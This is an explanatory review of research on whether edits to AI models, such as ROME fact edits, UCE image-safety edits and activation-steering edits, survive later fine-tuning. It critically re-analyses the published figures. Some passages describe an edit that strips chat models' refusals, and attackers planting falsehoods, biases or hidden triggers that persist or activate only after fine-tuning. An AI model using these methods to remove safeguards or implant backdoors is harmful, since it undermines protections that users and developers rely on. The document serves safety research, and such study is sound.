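# Re-editing and re-verifying edited AI models after fine-tuning

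## What are editing and fine-tuning, and where does the argument for re-editing come from?

Model editing changes one fact, association or behaviour in a trained AI model without retraining the whole model. For example, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that generates pictures from written prompts. Only 6% of the figures the model generated for the prompt "CEO" were women. The paper's method alters a small part of the model so that women and men appear about equally often.

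Suppose a studio then trains the edited model on anime pictures that have nothing to do with chief executives. This further training, called fine-tuning, adapts an existing model to a task, subject or style. Will half of the studio's anime executives still be women? In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked this question using Studio Ghibli films as the example style, and ran their experiment on 1,220 captioned images from the manga series Naruto. They found that fine-tuning often weakened edits, and concluded that developers need to edit again afterwards. If they are right, a company that fine-tunes an edited model may be relying on a protection that its own training has removed.

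### Weights and fine-tuning

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a grid of numbers (a matrix), performs some simple further steps, and passes the result on. The entries in these matrices are the model's weights. The developer sets them through training, by repeatedly running examples through the model and adjusting the weights slightly to make the right output more likely.

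Fine-tuning resumes the nudging on new data. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so the change is as large as the model itself. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights, and a hundred fully fine-tuned versions of it would fill about 35 terabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, cut this to about 354 gigabytes. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it:

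W₀ + BA

B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, as in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have fewer than 100,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. When training ends, the developer can add BA to W₀ and ship a single matrix. The finished model behaves differently from the original even though W₀ was frozen during training.

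DoRA is a variant of LoRA that splits each column of the matrix into a length and a direction. As *Dual Decomposition of Weights and Singular Value Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) sets it out, DoRA trains the lengths, m, directly and uses LoRA's small matrices for the directions:

W′ = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

The column-by-column division removes the old lengths. According to *ChainDoRA* (2026), DoRA was motivated by the observation that full fine-tuning and LoRA change lengths and directions in different patterns. DoRA outperformed LoRA on language and vision-language tasks.

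### The edit as an equation

Fine-tuning trains a model on a dataset, and the developer does not choose which weights store what the model learns. Editing aims at a specific change, such as making a language model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Researchers often test with false facts because the model cannot have learned them already. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME (rank-one model editing) that computes such changes algebraically.

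They treat one matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. The vector that goes in is a key k, which encodes the subject. The vector that comes out, Wk, is a value, which encodes what the model associates with that subject. An edit replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ such that

Ŵk∗ = v∗

where k∗ is the key for "Space Needle" and v∗ is a value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

To find the right layer, the researchers first ran 1,000 factual sentences through GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and scrambled the subject's name with noise, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token (word fragment) of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect passed through the layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP,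 the block that processes each token separately. ROME edits a matrix in one of these blocks.

To get k∗, ROME averages the matrix's input over short passages that end in the subject's name. To get v∗, it searches for the output vector that makes "Paris" most likely, with a penalty for disturbing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Then it applies a correction in one step:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

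Λ is the scaled difference between the value the developer wants and the value the matrix gives now. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse keeps the correction small for those keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives exactly v∗, until later training changes the matrix or the layers that produce the key.

ROME inserts one fact at a time and in only one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it which landmark Paris has. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a follow-up method, MEMIT, to write 10,000 facts at once into GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, by spreading the correction over six layers. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT gives up that exactness and minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together. *A Unified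 Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between the two methods.

Large batches and long sequences of edits tend to damage knowledge that nobody meant to touch. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a guard against this. It collects keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, their null space. It then projects the correction Δ onto those directions with a matrix P, so that

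(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the output for the protected facts stays as it was. In practice the method counts a direction as empty when it is nearly so, which makes the guarantee approximate. It also runs one way: the constraint shields old knowledge from the edit, and contains nothing to shield the edit from later training.

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes other editing methods, including some in which a second network computes the weight change and memory-based ones that keep new facts in a separate store and leave the weights alone. Editing can also target things other than facts, as in *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to a language model's moral judgements.

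### Edits to image models

A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges. Cross-attention layers in the generator connect the words to regions of the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method behind the CEO example, rewrites the two matrices in each of these layers that process the text vectors. For each matrix it minimises

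Σ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ∗‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is over the concepts to change, the second is over the concepts to keep, and c is a concept's text vector. The formula uses the same key-and-value idea as ROME but relaxes it to least squares, as MEMIT does.

The choice of v∗ determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues set v∗ to the output for the word "art". To suppress nudity, they use the output for an empty prompt. To change the gender ratio in images of a "CEO", they add scaled vectors for "male" and "female", generate test images, count the genders with an image classifier and adjust the scaling until the ratio is within five percentage points of the target. Once the targets are set, solving for the new weights takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on UCE's objective to produce a sparse matrix, one with many zero entries.

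*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023), by contrast, edits the text encoder. It applies ROME's update to a single MLP layer, which makes up 0.24% of the model's weights. To make "The Prince of Wales" yield Prince William, it searches for a v∗ that moves the prompt's encoding toward that of "Prince William" and away from those of "Prince Charles" and unrelated phrases. He et al. describe the edit as a change to cross-attention layers, but the original paper states that it changes an MLP layer. The edit's location matters because a developer can fine-tune either the text encoder or the image generator alone.

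### How researchers test whether an edit survives

Three measures recur in this research. Suppose that an edit tells a language model that Michael Jordan played baseball.

- Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the intended new answer: asked for Jordan's sport in the wording used for the edit, it answers "baseball".
- Generality is the share of related or reworded prompts on which the edit also works, such as "What sport does he play professionally?"
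- Specificity is the share of prompts about other things that the edit leaves alone. Kobe Bryant should still play basketball.

Scores under these names are not always comparable. On CounterFact, a common set of false facts, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On zsRE, a question-answering set, the new answer must be the model's top choice, which is harder. For pictures, Arad and colleagues generate 25 images per prompt and use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to determine which description each one fits. For gender balance, He and colleagues measure how far the share of women is from 50%.

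To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the edit, they compare four versions of the same model.

| Version | Edited | Fine-tuned | In the CEO example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | draws mostly men |
| Edited | yes | no | draws women and men about equally |
| Fine-tuned | no | yes | draws in anime style, with no correction for bias |
| Edited then fine-tuned | yes | yes | draws in anime style; the gender balance shows whether the edit survived |

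The loss that matters is the drop from the edited model to the model that is edited and then fine-tuned. The model that is only fine-tuned is a control. Fine-tuning on an anime collection full of female characters could raise the share of women in images of CEOs without any edit, and without this control a researcher might wrongly conclude that an edit had survived. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to language models and tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Wen and Zhang add another control, a set of 100 unedited facts that the model learned in its original training. If fine-tuning erased those facts too, the problem would be ordinary forgetting and would have little to do with editing.

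### Narrow edits and broad safety training

All of these methods make narrow changes. The developer can name the subject, the new value and the matrices that changed, and can check the result with a handful of prompts. By contrast, developers teach a chatbot to refuse by training it on large numbers of examples until it declines many kinds of harmful requests, including ones that no example covered. They can't describe the result of that training in a single equation or confirm that it is intact with a short list of prompts.

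An edit that suppresses nudity is a safeguard, as is a trained refusal, so He and colleagues state their conclusion broadly, as a matter of maintaining "beneficial safety and alignment properties". Their experiments, however, cover edits to image models. The evidence on trained refusals comes from other studies that used other measures, and a finding about one kind of safeguard does not necessarily apply to the other.

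### The argument for re-editing

Laid out in steps, the case that He and colleagues make for "re-editing after fine-tuning" runs as follows.

1. **Edits carry safety properties.** UCE shows that they can, since it reduces bias and removes unsafe content. How much hangs on them in practice is less clear. If most of a model's safety comes from training, the more important question is whether safety training survives ordinary fine-tuning better than edits do.
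2. **Developers fine-tune the models they deploy.** Few would dispute this. Cloud providers and model-sharing sites distribute LoRA add-ons so that one base model can serve many customers. What is uncertain is whether other changes, such as compression and merging, raise the same problem, and what developers and laws require of whoever makes the change.
3. **Fine-tuning can remove those properties.** This is an empirical claim. It depends on how much of an edit survives fine-tuning, and on why fine-tuning undoes edits and refusals in the first place.
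4. **So someone must check the properties after fine-tuning and restore any that are lost.** This conclusion needs more than the premises above it. It assumes that a safety test of a fine-tuned model can be trusted, that enough testing is affordable, and that a lost edit or safeguard can be restored. It would also lose much of its force if edits could be made to last.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "can" in the third step to "must" in the fourth. Edits sometimes fail, so checking makes sense when failure is likely or harmful enough to justify the effort, but it does not follow that every model needs a check after every change.

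He and colleagues present re-editing as one of two options, recommending "re-editing or designing new defenses". A year later, Cheng and colleagues, whose team shares a senior member with the earlier one, described "costly re-editing after every adaptation step" as a burden and called for editing methods that are compatible with later fine-tuning.

Both teams also point out that erasing edits can be useful, because an attacker can use the same algebra to plant a falsehood, a bias or a hidden trigger in a model and then share it. Fine-tuning may clean such a model if it erases edits, but if the edits persist, every model built on it inherits the damage. The owner of the CEO edit knows which prompt to try, but a developer who fine-tunes a suspect model to clean it does not know what to look for, and so cannot easily confirm that a malicious edit is gone.

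## How much of an edit survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can leave an edit nearly intact or remove it entirely. In one study, full fine-tuning reduced the efficacy of edits by about 5% on average in GPT-J and about 74% in Llama 2. The published averages need careful reading because several of the tables contain errors and the same drop in score can mean quite different things. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one after both are fine-tuned shows how much the edit still contributes.

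### Gender balance in images

He and colleagues used UCE to balance the sexes in six professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model in four ways. They generated 30 images per profession from each version and used CLIP to classify the people in them. "CEO" scored 0.88 in the original model and 0.50 after the edit. Full fine-tuning on the Naruto images raised the edited model's score to 0.70 and the unedited model's to 0.93. The edit lowered the score by 0.38 before fine-tuning and by 0.23 after it, so about 60% of its effect survived.

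The meaning of this score is unclear. The paper defines it as the distance from an equal split, with 0 as perfect balance. By that definition, an edited score of 0.50 would mean that three in four CEOs were still of one sex. The numbers look more like shares, with 0.50 as parity, because the edit brings all six professions to between 0.50 and 0.63 and the paper treats movement in either direction from those values as degradation. However, 0.88 is exactly what the paper's formula gives for a model in which 6% of CEOs are women, the figure in the original UCE paper. For the CEO edit, the surviving fraction is the same under both readings.

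If the scores are shares, we can average their distance from parity across the six professions. DreamBooth, the fourth method, teaches an image model one particular object or pet from three to five pictures.

| Fine-tuning | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Full | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| LoRA | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DoRA | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| DreamBooth | 0.29 | 0.10 |

After every kind of fine-tuning, the edited model is better balanced than its unedited twin. Roughly half to three quarters of the correction remains.

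He et al. conclude, more pessimistically, that all four methods degrade the edit in all six professions. They reach this conclusion because their measure, Δ, is the absolute difference between the edited model's scores before and after fine-tuning, so a shift towards balance counts as much as a shift away from it. For example, the score for "housekeeper" went from 0.58 to 0.43 under full fine-tuning. Those scores are about equally far from parity if read as shares, but the change counts as 0.15 in the average.

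Chance also affects the scores. If they are plain counts, two batches of 30 images from the same perfectly balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average. The average Δ was barely higher, at 0.115 each for full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA. These averages don't support the paper's headline finding that DoRA erases edits most aggressively. The average was 0.057 for DreamBooth, which in this set-up learns a new word for the object and leaves the model's other weights frozen.

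The same team also tested 90 ReFACT edits, which change what an object looks like or who holds a role. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 82% to 84% of them still worked after LoRA and 75% to 82% after DoRA, depending on the size of the added matrices. In SDXL, a larger model, only 17% to 36% worked after LoRA, but the edits had been less effective there even before fine-tuning. The paper's abstract calls UCE the more robust editing method, but its results section describes ReFACT's edits as less sensitive to fine-tuning than UCE's gender edits. The two methods were tested on different tasks with different scores, so the data don't show which is more robust.

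### Unsafe images

The test more relevant to safety used a UCE edit that suppresses violence, nudity and other unsafe content. He and colleagues drew 50 prompts at random from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce such images. They had people label the generated images because they found automatic detectors unreliable.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
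| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning, no edit | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Edited, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| LoRA, no edit | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Edited, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| DoRA, no edit | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Edited, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The edit cut the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2. Fine-tuning raised it to 11 with LoRA, 8 with full fine-tuning and 5 with DoRA. With only 50 prompts, the rise from 2 to 5 could easily be chance and the rise to 8 is borderline, but the rise to 11 is hard to attribute to chance.

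The number of safe images also rose in two of the three cases, from 36 to 39 and to 42, because no images were blacked out. Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter that replaces a picture with a black square when it classes the picture as explicit. The edited model triggered this filter seven times before fine-tuning, but never after full fine-tuning or DoRA. All 50 prompts then produced a visible picture that someone could label, so the safe and unsafe counts could both rise.

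Whether the edit survived depends on how one counts the blacked-out squares. If only visible unsafe images count, full fine-tuning removed all of the edit's benefit, since the model produced 8 with the edit and 8 without it. If every blacked-out image was also unsafe, the model produced 8 with the edit and 18 without it, a gap as wide as the one before fine-tuning (9 against 18). On this count, DoRA gives 5 against 16, and only LoRA, with 15 against 18, leaves little of the edit. Running the 50 prompts again with the filter off would show how many of the blacked-out images were unsafe. He and colleagues switched the filter off for their illustrations but left it on for the counts.

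Here too, the paper's Δ does not measure loss. DoRA's additional safe images (42 against 36) should count in its favour, yet the paper gives it the largest Δ for safe images of the three methods. The paper also reports this Δ as 8, although the difference is 6.

In a test on FLUX, a newer image model, fine-tuning undid half of the edit's improvement. The original model produced 11 unsafe images, and the edited model produced 3 before fine-tuning and 7 after. Without the edit, the fine-tuned model produced 9, only two more than with it.

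### Facts in language models

Language-model studies test far more edits. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of the study that grew to 254 configurations in 2026. The researchers used MEMIT or AlphaEdit to write 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into each model, then fine-tuned it on 170,000 commonsense questions, nearly all multiple-choice. They summarized the results as relative loss, the fall in efficacy divided by efficacy before fine-tuning. On zsRE, where an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, relative loss averaged about 16% for GPT-J, 41% for GPT2-XL and 40% for Llama 2.

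These averages combine very different results. The losses in the table below are recalculated from the paper's efficacy scores, because the paper's own table of losses swaps the LoRA and DoRA columns and has a few wrong entries.

| Model | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 22% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT2-XL | 45% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 20% | 74% |

The paper states that full fine-tuning impairs markedly more edits than LoRA or DoRA, but the opposite is true for GPT-J. With 1,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's edit efficacy fell from 99.1% to 98.7% after full fine-tuning and to 84.5% after LoRA. The 35% figure for GPT2-XL averages two extremes. MEMIT edits performed slightly better after full fine-tuning than before, while AlphaEdit edits lost about 73%.

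GPT-J may have been resilient because full fine-tuning taught it rather little. Without any edits, it averaged 37% on the eight tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64% after LoRA and 68% after DoRA. The same edits might not survive more effective training.

Llama 2 has the reverse problem, because full fine-tuning seems to have damaged its knowledge in general. The CounterFact test only measures which of two answers the model rates as more likely, so guessing scores 50%. On the specificity test, which covers facts that nobody had edited, unedited Llama 2 scored 91% before full fine-tuning and 50% after it. Edits to Llama 2 scored 47% to 49% after the fine-tuning. Much of the edit loss that the study reports for this model is therefore ordinary forgetting, which would be a bigger problem for a developer than a lost edit.

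The LoRA results are easier to interpret because the models still worked afterwards. The worst LoRA case on zsRE was Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, where efficacy fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. The paper calls this the largest drop of all, but several of its DoRA and full fine-tuning results are worse, and on CounterFact LoRA lowered efficacy for one set of edits from 87.43% to 37.90%. By the paper's measure, the zsRE case is a loss of 46%, but this understates the damage because zsRE asks about real facts, many of which Llama 2 already knew. The model scored 45.61% with no edits and 46.92% after LoRA with no edits. Editing had put it about 48 points ahead of the unedited model, and after LoRA the lead was 3.5 points, so more than 90% of what the edits had added was gone.

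The drop on CounterFact is larger in raw points but milder by this standard. The unedited model scored only about 11%, so the edited model's lead over it shrank from 76 points to 26, and about a third of that lead survived.

The same check changes the comparison between editing methods. Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's, and cite Llama 2 on zsRE, where MEMIT's losses under LoRA were small. But with 1,000 edits, MEMIT had raised Llama 2's score only a few points, to 51.4%, so LoRA had little improvement to remove. CounterFact offers a fairer test because 1,000 edits succeeded almost completely there with both methods. LoRA then reduced MEMIT's efficacy from 100% to 94% and AlphaEdit's from 99% to 52%, which supports the claim for Llama 2 better than the zsRE result does. The claim fails for GPT-J on CounterFact, where 1,000 AlphaEdit edits lost nothing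 under LoRA.

Fine-tuning usually reduced edit efficacy more when the model had more edits. After GPT-J was edited with MEMIT and fine-tuned with LoRA, efficacy on zsRE fell from above 96% to 89% for 100 edits, 85% for 1,000 and 67% for 10,000.

It is still unclear whether DoRA or LoRA does more damage. Two of the DoRA results, for 100 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J and in Llama 2, match the scores before fine-tuning to two decimal places on efficacy, generality and specificity. Such a match is so unlikely that someone probably copied the numbers from the wrong column. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the score fell from 93% to 52% after DoRA fine-tuning.

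### Edits that flip

Efficacy is an average over many edits, so it can stay the same while fine-tuning changes which edits work. Suppose a developer makes 100 edits and 90 succeed. Fine-tuning then erases nine of the successful edits, while nine of the ten failed edits start to work. Efficacy is 90% both before and after fine-tuning, even if one of the erased edits was the one that mattered for safety.

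Cheng and colleagues therefore introduced the Edit Flip Ratio:

Edit Flip Ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it / edits that worked before fine-tuning

In the example it is 9/90, or 10%. (The paper describes the ratio this way in words, though its formula divides by all edits, which would give 9%.) They sort individual edits by what happened to them:

- A stable edit works before and after fine-tuning. Told that Edwin of Northumbria's religion was Islam, the model still gave that answer afterwards.
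- An erased edit works at first and then fails. One edit moved the employer of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning the model answered "London".
- An emergent edit fails at first and works after fine-tuning. An edit was supposed to make French the native language of Symeon of Polotsk, a seventeenth-century churchman. The edited model still answered "Russian", and the fine-tuned one answered "French".

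Some edits never work at any stage, and the paper calls these impossible.

Emergent edits are strange because fine-tuning on commonsense questions is unlikely to have taught a model that Symeon spoke French. Presumably the edit had already made "French" more likely, and fine-tuning happened to make it the top answer. Emergent edits account for cases in which fine-tuning appears to improve editing, as when GPT2-XL's efficacy with 1,000 MEMIT edits rose from 77.9% to 81.2% after full fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that common words such as "English" or "piano" survive or emerge more readily than rare ones such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Their evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and the erased answers include "Poland" and "Philadelphia", which are not rare.

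In GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE, the reported Edit Flip Ratio was 15.6% after LoRA and 3.6% after full fine-tuning, in line with the efficacy results. Other reported ratios cannot be right. For 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact, efficacy was 100% both before and after LoRA, so no edit flipped, yet the table gives a ratio of 3%. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on the same dataset, DoRA lowered efficacy by almost 17 points, which requires at least that share of edits to flip, yet the reported ratio was under 0.5%. The measure is good, but the published values are not a reliable estimate of how often edits flip.

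He and colleagues had a similar problem counting changed labels in their image experiments. They report that 12 of FLUX's 43 safe images stopped being safe after fine-tuning, but only ten of the 50 images had a label other than "safe" afterward.

### Edited facts and learned facts

Wen and Zhang set 50 edited facts against their 100 unedited controls, choosing only facts of which the model had been confident. They compared ROME and MEMIT with two other ways of editing: ordinary training restricted to a single layer, and MALMEN, in which a second network computes the weight change. Every edit succeeded at first. Then they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on one of four tasks:

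| Task | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Continuing ordinary web text | 60,000 |
| Short factual statements in the format of the edits | 3,000 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 25,000 |
| Answering instructions, as a chatbot does | 10,000 |

They removed training texts that mentioned the tested facts, so the fine-tuning data did not contradict the edits. They also stopped each run when the model reached a fixed level of performance on its new task. This makes the comparison fairer than a fixed number of steps would, since some edited models take longer to train.

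The model generally lost more of the edited facts than the unedited ones during fine-tuning. Retention of the unedited facts fell from 100% to about 80% when the researchers edited the model, then stayed near 80% through all four kinds of fine-tuning. Retention of the edited facts started at 100% and kept falling.

Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction task on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, with 100,000 examples. After fine-tuning, 37% of the ROME edits survived, compared with 82% of the unedited facts. Single-layer training kept 63% of its edits and MALMEN kept 82%, the same as the unedited facts. This comparison slightly favors MALMEN. If the unedited facts behaved as they did in GPT-2 XL, they had lost about 20 points before fine-tuning began, while the MALMEN edits lost theirs during fine-tuning.

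How well edits survived depended heavily on how closely the fine-tuning data matched them. ROME's edits survived worst after fine-tuning on web text, film reviews and instructions. After fine-tuning on short factual statements, which have the same format as the edits, they survived better than those of any other method, while MALMEN's survived less well than they did after the other tasks. A developer who tests an editing method with one kind of fine-tuning can't assume that the result will hold for another.

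The design has a confound because the edited facts are false and the control facts are true, so only the edits conflicted with whatever the model had already learned. Updating an outdated fact creates the same conflict, so the comparison is still relevant to practice, but it is less relevant to edits that add something new.

One of their examples also shows why CounterFact scores can look reassuring. The original GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 26% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. A ROME edit changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 99%. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited model on web text. After 1.2 passes through the data, "Intel" led with 17%, "Apple" had 4.9%, and "Microsoft" was not in the top three. By CounterFact's standard the edit still works, because "Apple" remains more likely than "Microsoft", even though the model will now answer "Intel"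 when a user asks.

When an edited fact disappeared in these experiments, the model rarely went back to the original answer and usually gave another item of the same type. A developer who checks only for the old error will therefore miss many lost edits.

### Newer models and edits to behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from small and old models. GPT2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021, and the largest language model in either fact-editing study has eight billion weights. Cheng and colleagues also tried an eight-billion-weight DeepSeek model from 2025, but dropped it before fine-tuning because 100 zsRE edits raised its efficacy only from 25% to about 31%. Nearly all the edits concern facts, and the safety edits cover only six professions and 50 prompts for each of two image models.

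A study from August 2026 fills part of this gap. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the behaviour of five chat models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. They ran two sets of prompts through each model, one that elicits the behaviour and one that does not, and took the average difference in its internal activations as a direction d. Then they changed the matrices that write to the model's main internal stream:

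W′ = W − a · ddᵀW

With a = 1, this removes everything those matrices write along d, and a smaller value removes only part of it. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the behaviour. One edit suppressed refusals, which makes the model less safe but let the researchers study a safety-related behaviour that is easy to measure. The other edit made answers shorter.

The refusal edit reduced the average refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. After 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general dataset of instructions and answers, the rate rose back to 61%. Averaged over the five models, the edit lost 69% of its effect. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the edited models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the answers. The refusal rate was then 7%, and the edit lost only 2% of its effect.

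Glass and colleagues warn against concluding that reinforcement learning undoes less of an edit, since the two runs used different data. They attribute the difference to how strongly each run trained the model against the edit. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, which show the model exactly what the edit had suppressed, whereas the reward model only gave harmful answers low scores. Examples of the suppressed behavior may therefore be enough to undo most of an edit even at one in a thousand, a share that a developer could easily overlook in a large dataset.

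Results after supervised fine-tuning vary widely by model. A value of 100% means the edit's full effect remained, and a negative value means the model moved past its original behaviour, in the opposite direction from the edit.

| Model | Weights | Refusal edit left | Brevity edit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 38% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 47% | 118% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 56% | 122% |
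| SOLAR | 10.7 billion | −4% | −3% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 15% | 29% |

The five models kept 73% of the brevity edit on average, but none was close to that average. The three Llama models kept all of it, and the other two lost most or all of it. Cheng and colleagues had suggested that edits in larger models are more robust, based on three models of different ages and designs. Here the two largest models kept the least of their edits, so size alone does not protect an edit. In nearly every case where the edited behaviour disappeared, the edit was still present in the weights, which is relevant to why fine-tuning undoes edits.

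These models are still far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither edit added a safeguard. Glass and colleagues recommend only that developers test an edited behaviour again after further training.

### Unwanted edits

It is bad if a planted edit survives fine-tuning. He and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning to remove unwanted edits, or DoRA as an alternative that takes less compute. But full fine-tuning did not work on GPT-J, where at least 99% of 1,000 false CounterFact statements written in with MEMIT still counted as successful edits afterwards.

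Based on figures from Glass and colleagues, someone who fine-tunes a model edited to remove its refusals might unintentionally restore two thirds of them if the training uses ordinary instructions, but almost none with different training.

Partial survival is a problem both for people who rely on a protective edit, who need nearly all of it to last, and for people trying to remove a malicious edit, who need nearly all of it gone. Even complete erasure does not restore the correct answer. As the Windows Mobile example showed, a model that has forgotten a planted "Apple" may well answer "Intel".

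Emergent edits add a risk that neither team explores. An attacker's edit may fail at first and begin to work only after the model's new owner has fine-tuned the model. Tests run before fine-tuning would not catch such an edit, even if the owner knew exactly which question to ask.

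## Why does fine-tuning undo edits and refusals?

A method such as ROME computes an edit for one weight matrix and one key, and fine-tuning can change both. A few lines of algebra show how such an edit fails even when its correction is still in the weights, which Glass and colleagues found was usually the case. There is no similar equation for refusals. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning weakens them, but disagree about whether it damages a model's ability to recognise harmful requests or only stops that ability from affecting the output.

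### When the matrix or the key changes

ROME chooses Ŵ so that Ŵk∗ = v∗. If fine-tuning adds D to the edited matrix, and training in earlier layers moves the key by δ, the output becomes

(Ŵ + D)(k∗ + δ) = v∗ + Dk∗ + Ŵδ + Dδ

Every term after v∗ is a departure from the value that the developer chose.

A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the effect. Its first output stands for Seattle and its second for Paris, and the model places the Space Needle in the city with the larger output. The original matrix W is the identity, which returns its input unchanged, so the key (1, 0) gives the answer Seattle. The developer wants the key to produce v∗ = (0, 1) instead. With C also set to the identity, ROME's formula gives Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row. Multiplying Ŵ by the key gives (0, 1), so the model answers Paris.

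Now suppose that fine-tuning adds D = [[0.6, 0], [−0.6, 0]]:

(Ŵ + D)k∗ = (0, 1) + (0.6, −0.6) = (0.6, 0.4)

Seattle wins again, although Ŵ is still there in the sum.

The edit can also fail when the edited matrix doesn't change. If earlier layers rotate the key to (0.6, −0.8) without changing its length, Ŵ returns (0, −0.2). Zero is larger than −0.2, so the answer is again Seattle.

Two changes that are harmless separately can undo the edit together. Halving D gives an output of (0.3, 0.7), and a key of (0.8, −0.6) gives (0, 0.2), so Paris wins both times. With both changes, the output is (0.24, −0.04), so Paris loses.

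The size of D matters less than its effect on the key. For example, [[0, 5], [0, 5]] is a much larger change, but its product with k∗ is zero, so the edit stays intact. In plain gradient descent, a training example with input x changes the matrix by a multiple of exᵀ, where e is the error signal at the layer's output. This changes the output for k∗ in proportion to x·k∗, so inputs that resemble the edit's key interfere most. The interference isn't always harmful, because e can point in a helpful direction. This may be why ROME's edits held up well against training data in their own format.

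An experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps separate the two routes. They wrote 1,000 facts into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned either the edited layers alone or all the others. Efficacy on CounterFact fell from 100% to 57.8% when they trained only the edited layers. Freezing those layers makes D zero, but efficacy still fell to 60.3%, so freezing the edited matrix does not protect the edit. In that case, either the keys had moved or later layers had stopped turning v∗ into the intended answer.

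The paper's more surprising conclusion, that training only some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them, is unreliable because someone probably copied the wrong model's results into the control. In that control, efficacy stayed at 90.55% after training every layer, but the paper's main results for the same edits in Llama 2 are 52.4% after LoRA and 56.9% after DoRA. The 90.55% figure is exactly the paper's score for GPT2-XL after DoRA, and the control for 100 edits also matches GPT2-XL's score.

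### Small shifts and large ones

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far editing and fine-tuning move a model's activations, the vectors that pass between layers. They used 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. At each layer, they took the difference between the changed model's activations and the original model's, then compared the lengths and directions of these differences.

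Edits caused small shifts, mostly from the edited layers onward. Fine-tuning caused larger shifts across all layers, nearly at right angles to those from the edits. The researchers suggest that these broad shifts overwhelm the local ones.

An orthogonal shift can undo an edit without reversing it, by promoting a third answer. Suppose a model scores Microsoft, Apple and Intel, and an edit changes the scores from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). If fine-tuning then adds (0, 0, 1.2), a shift orthogonal to the edit's, Intel has the highest score. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, the edited answer about Windows Mobile changed to "Intel" in the same way, rather than back to the original "Microsoft".

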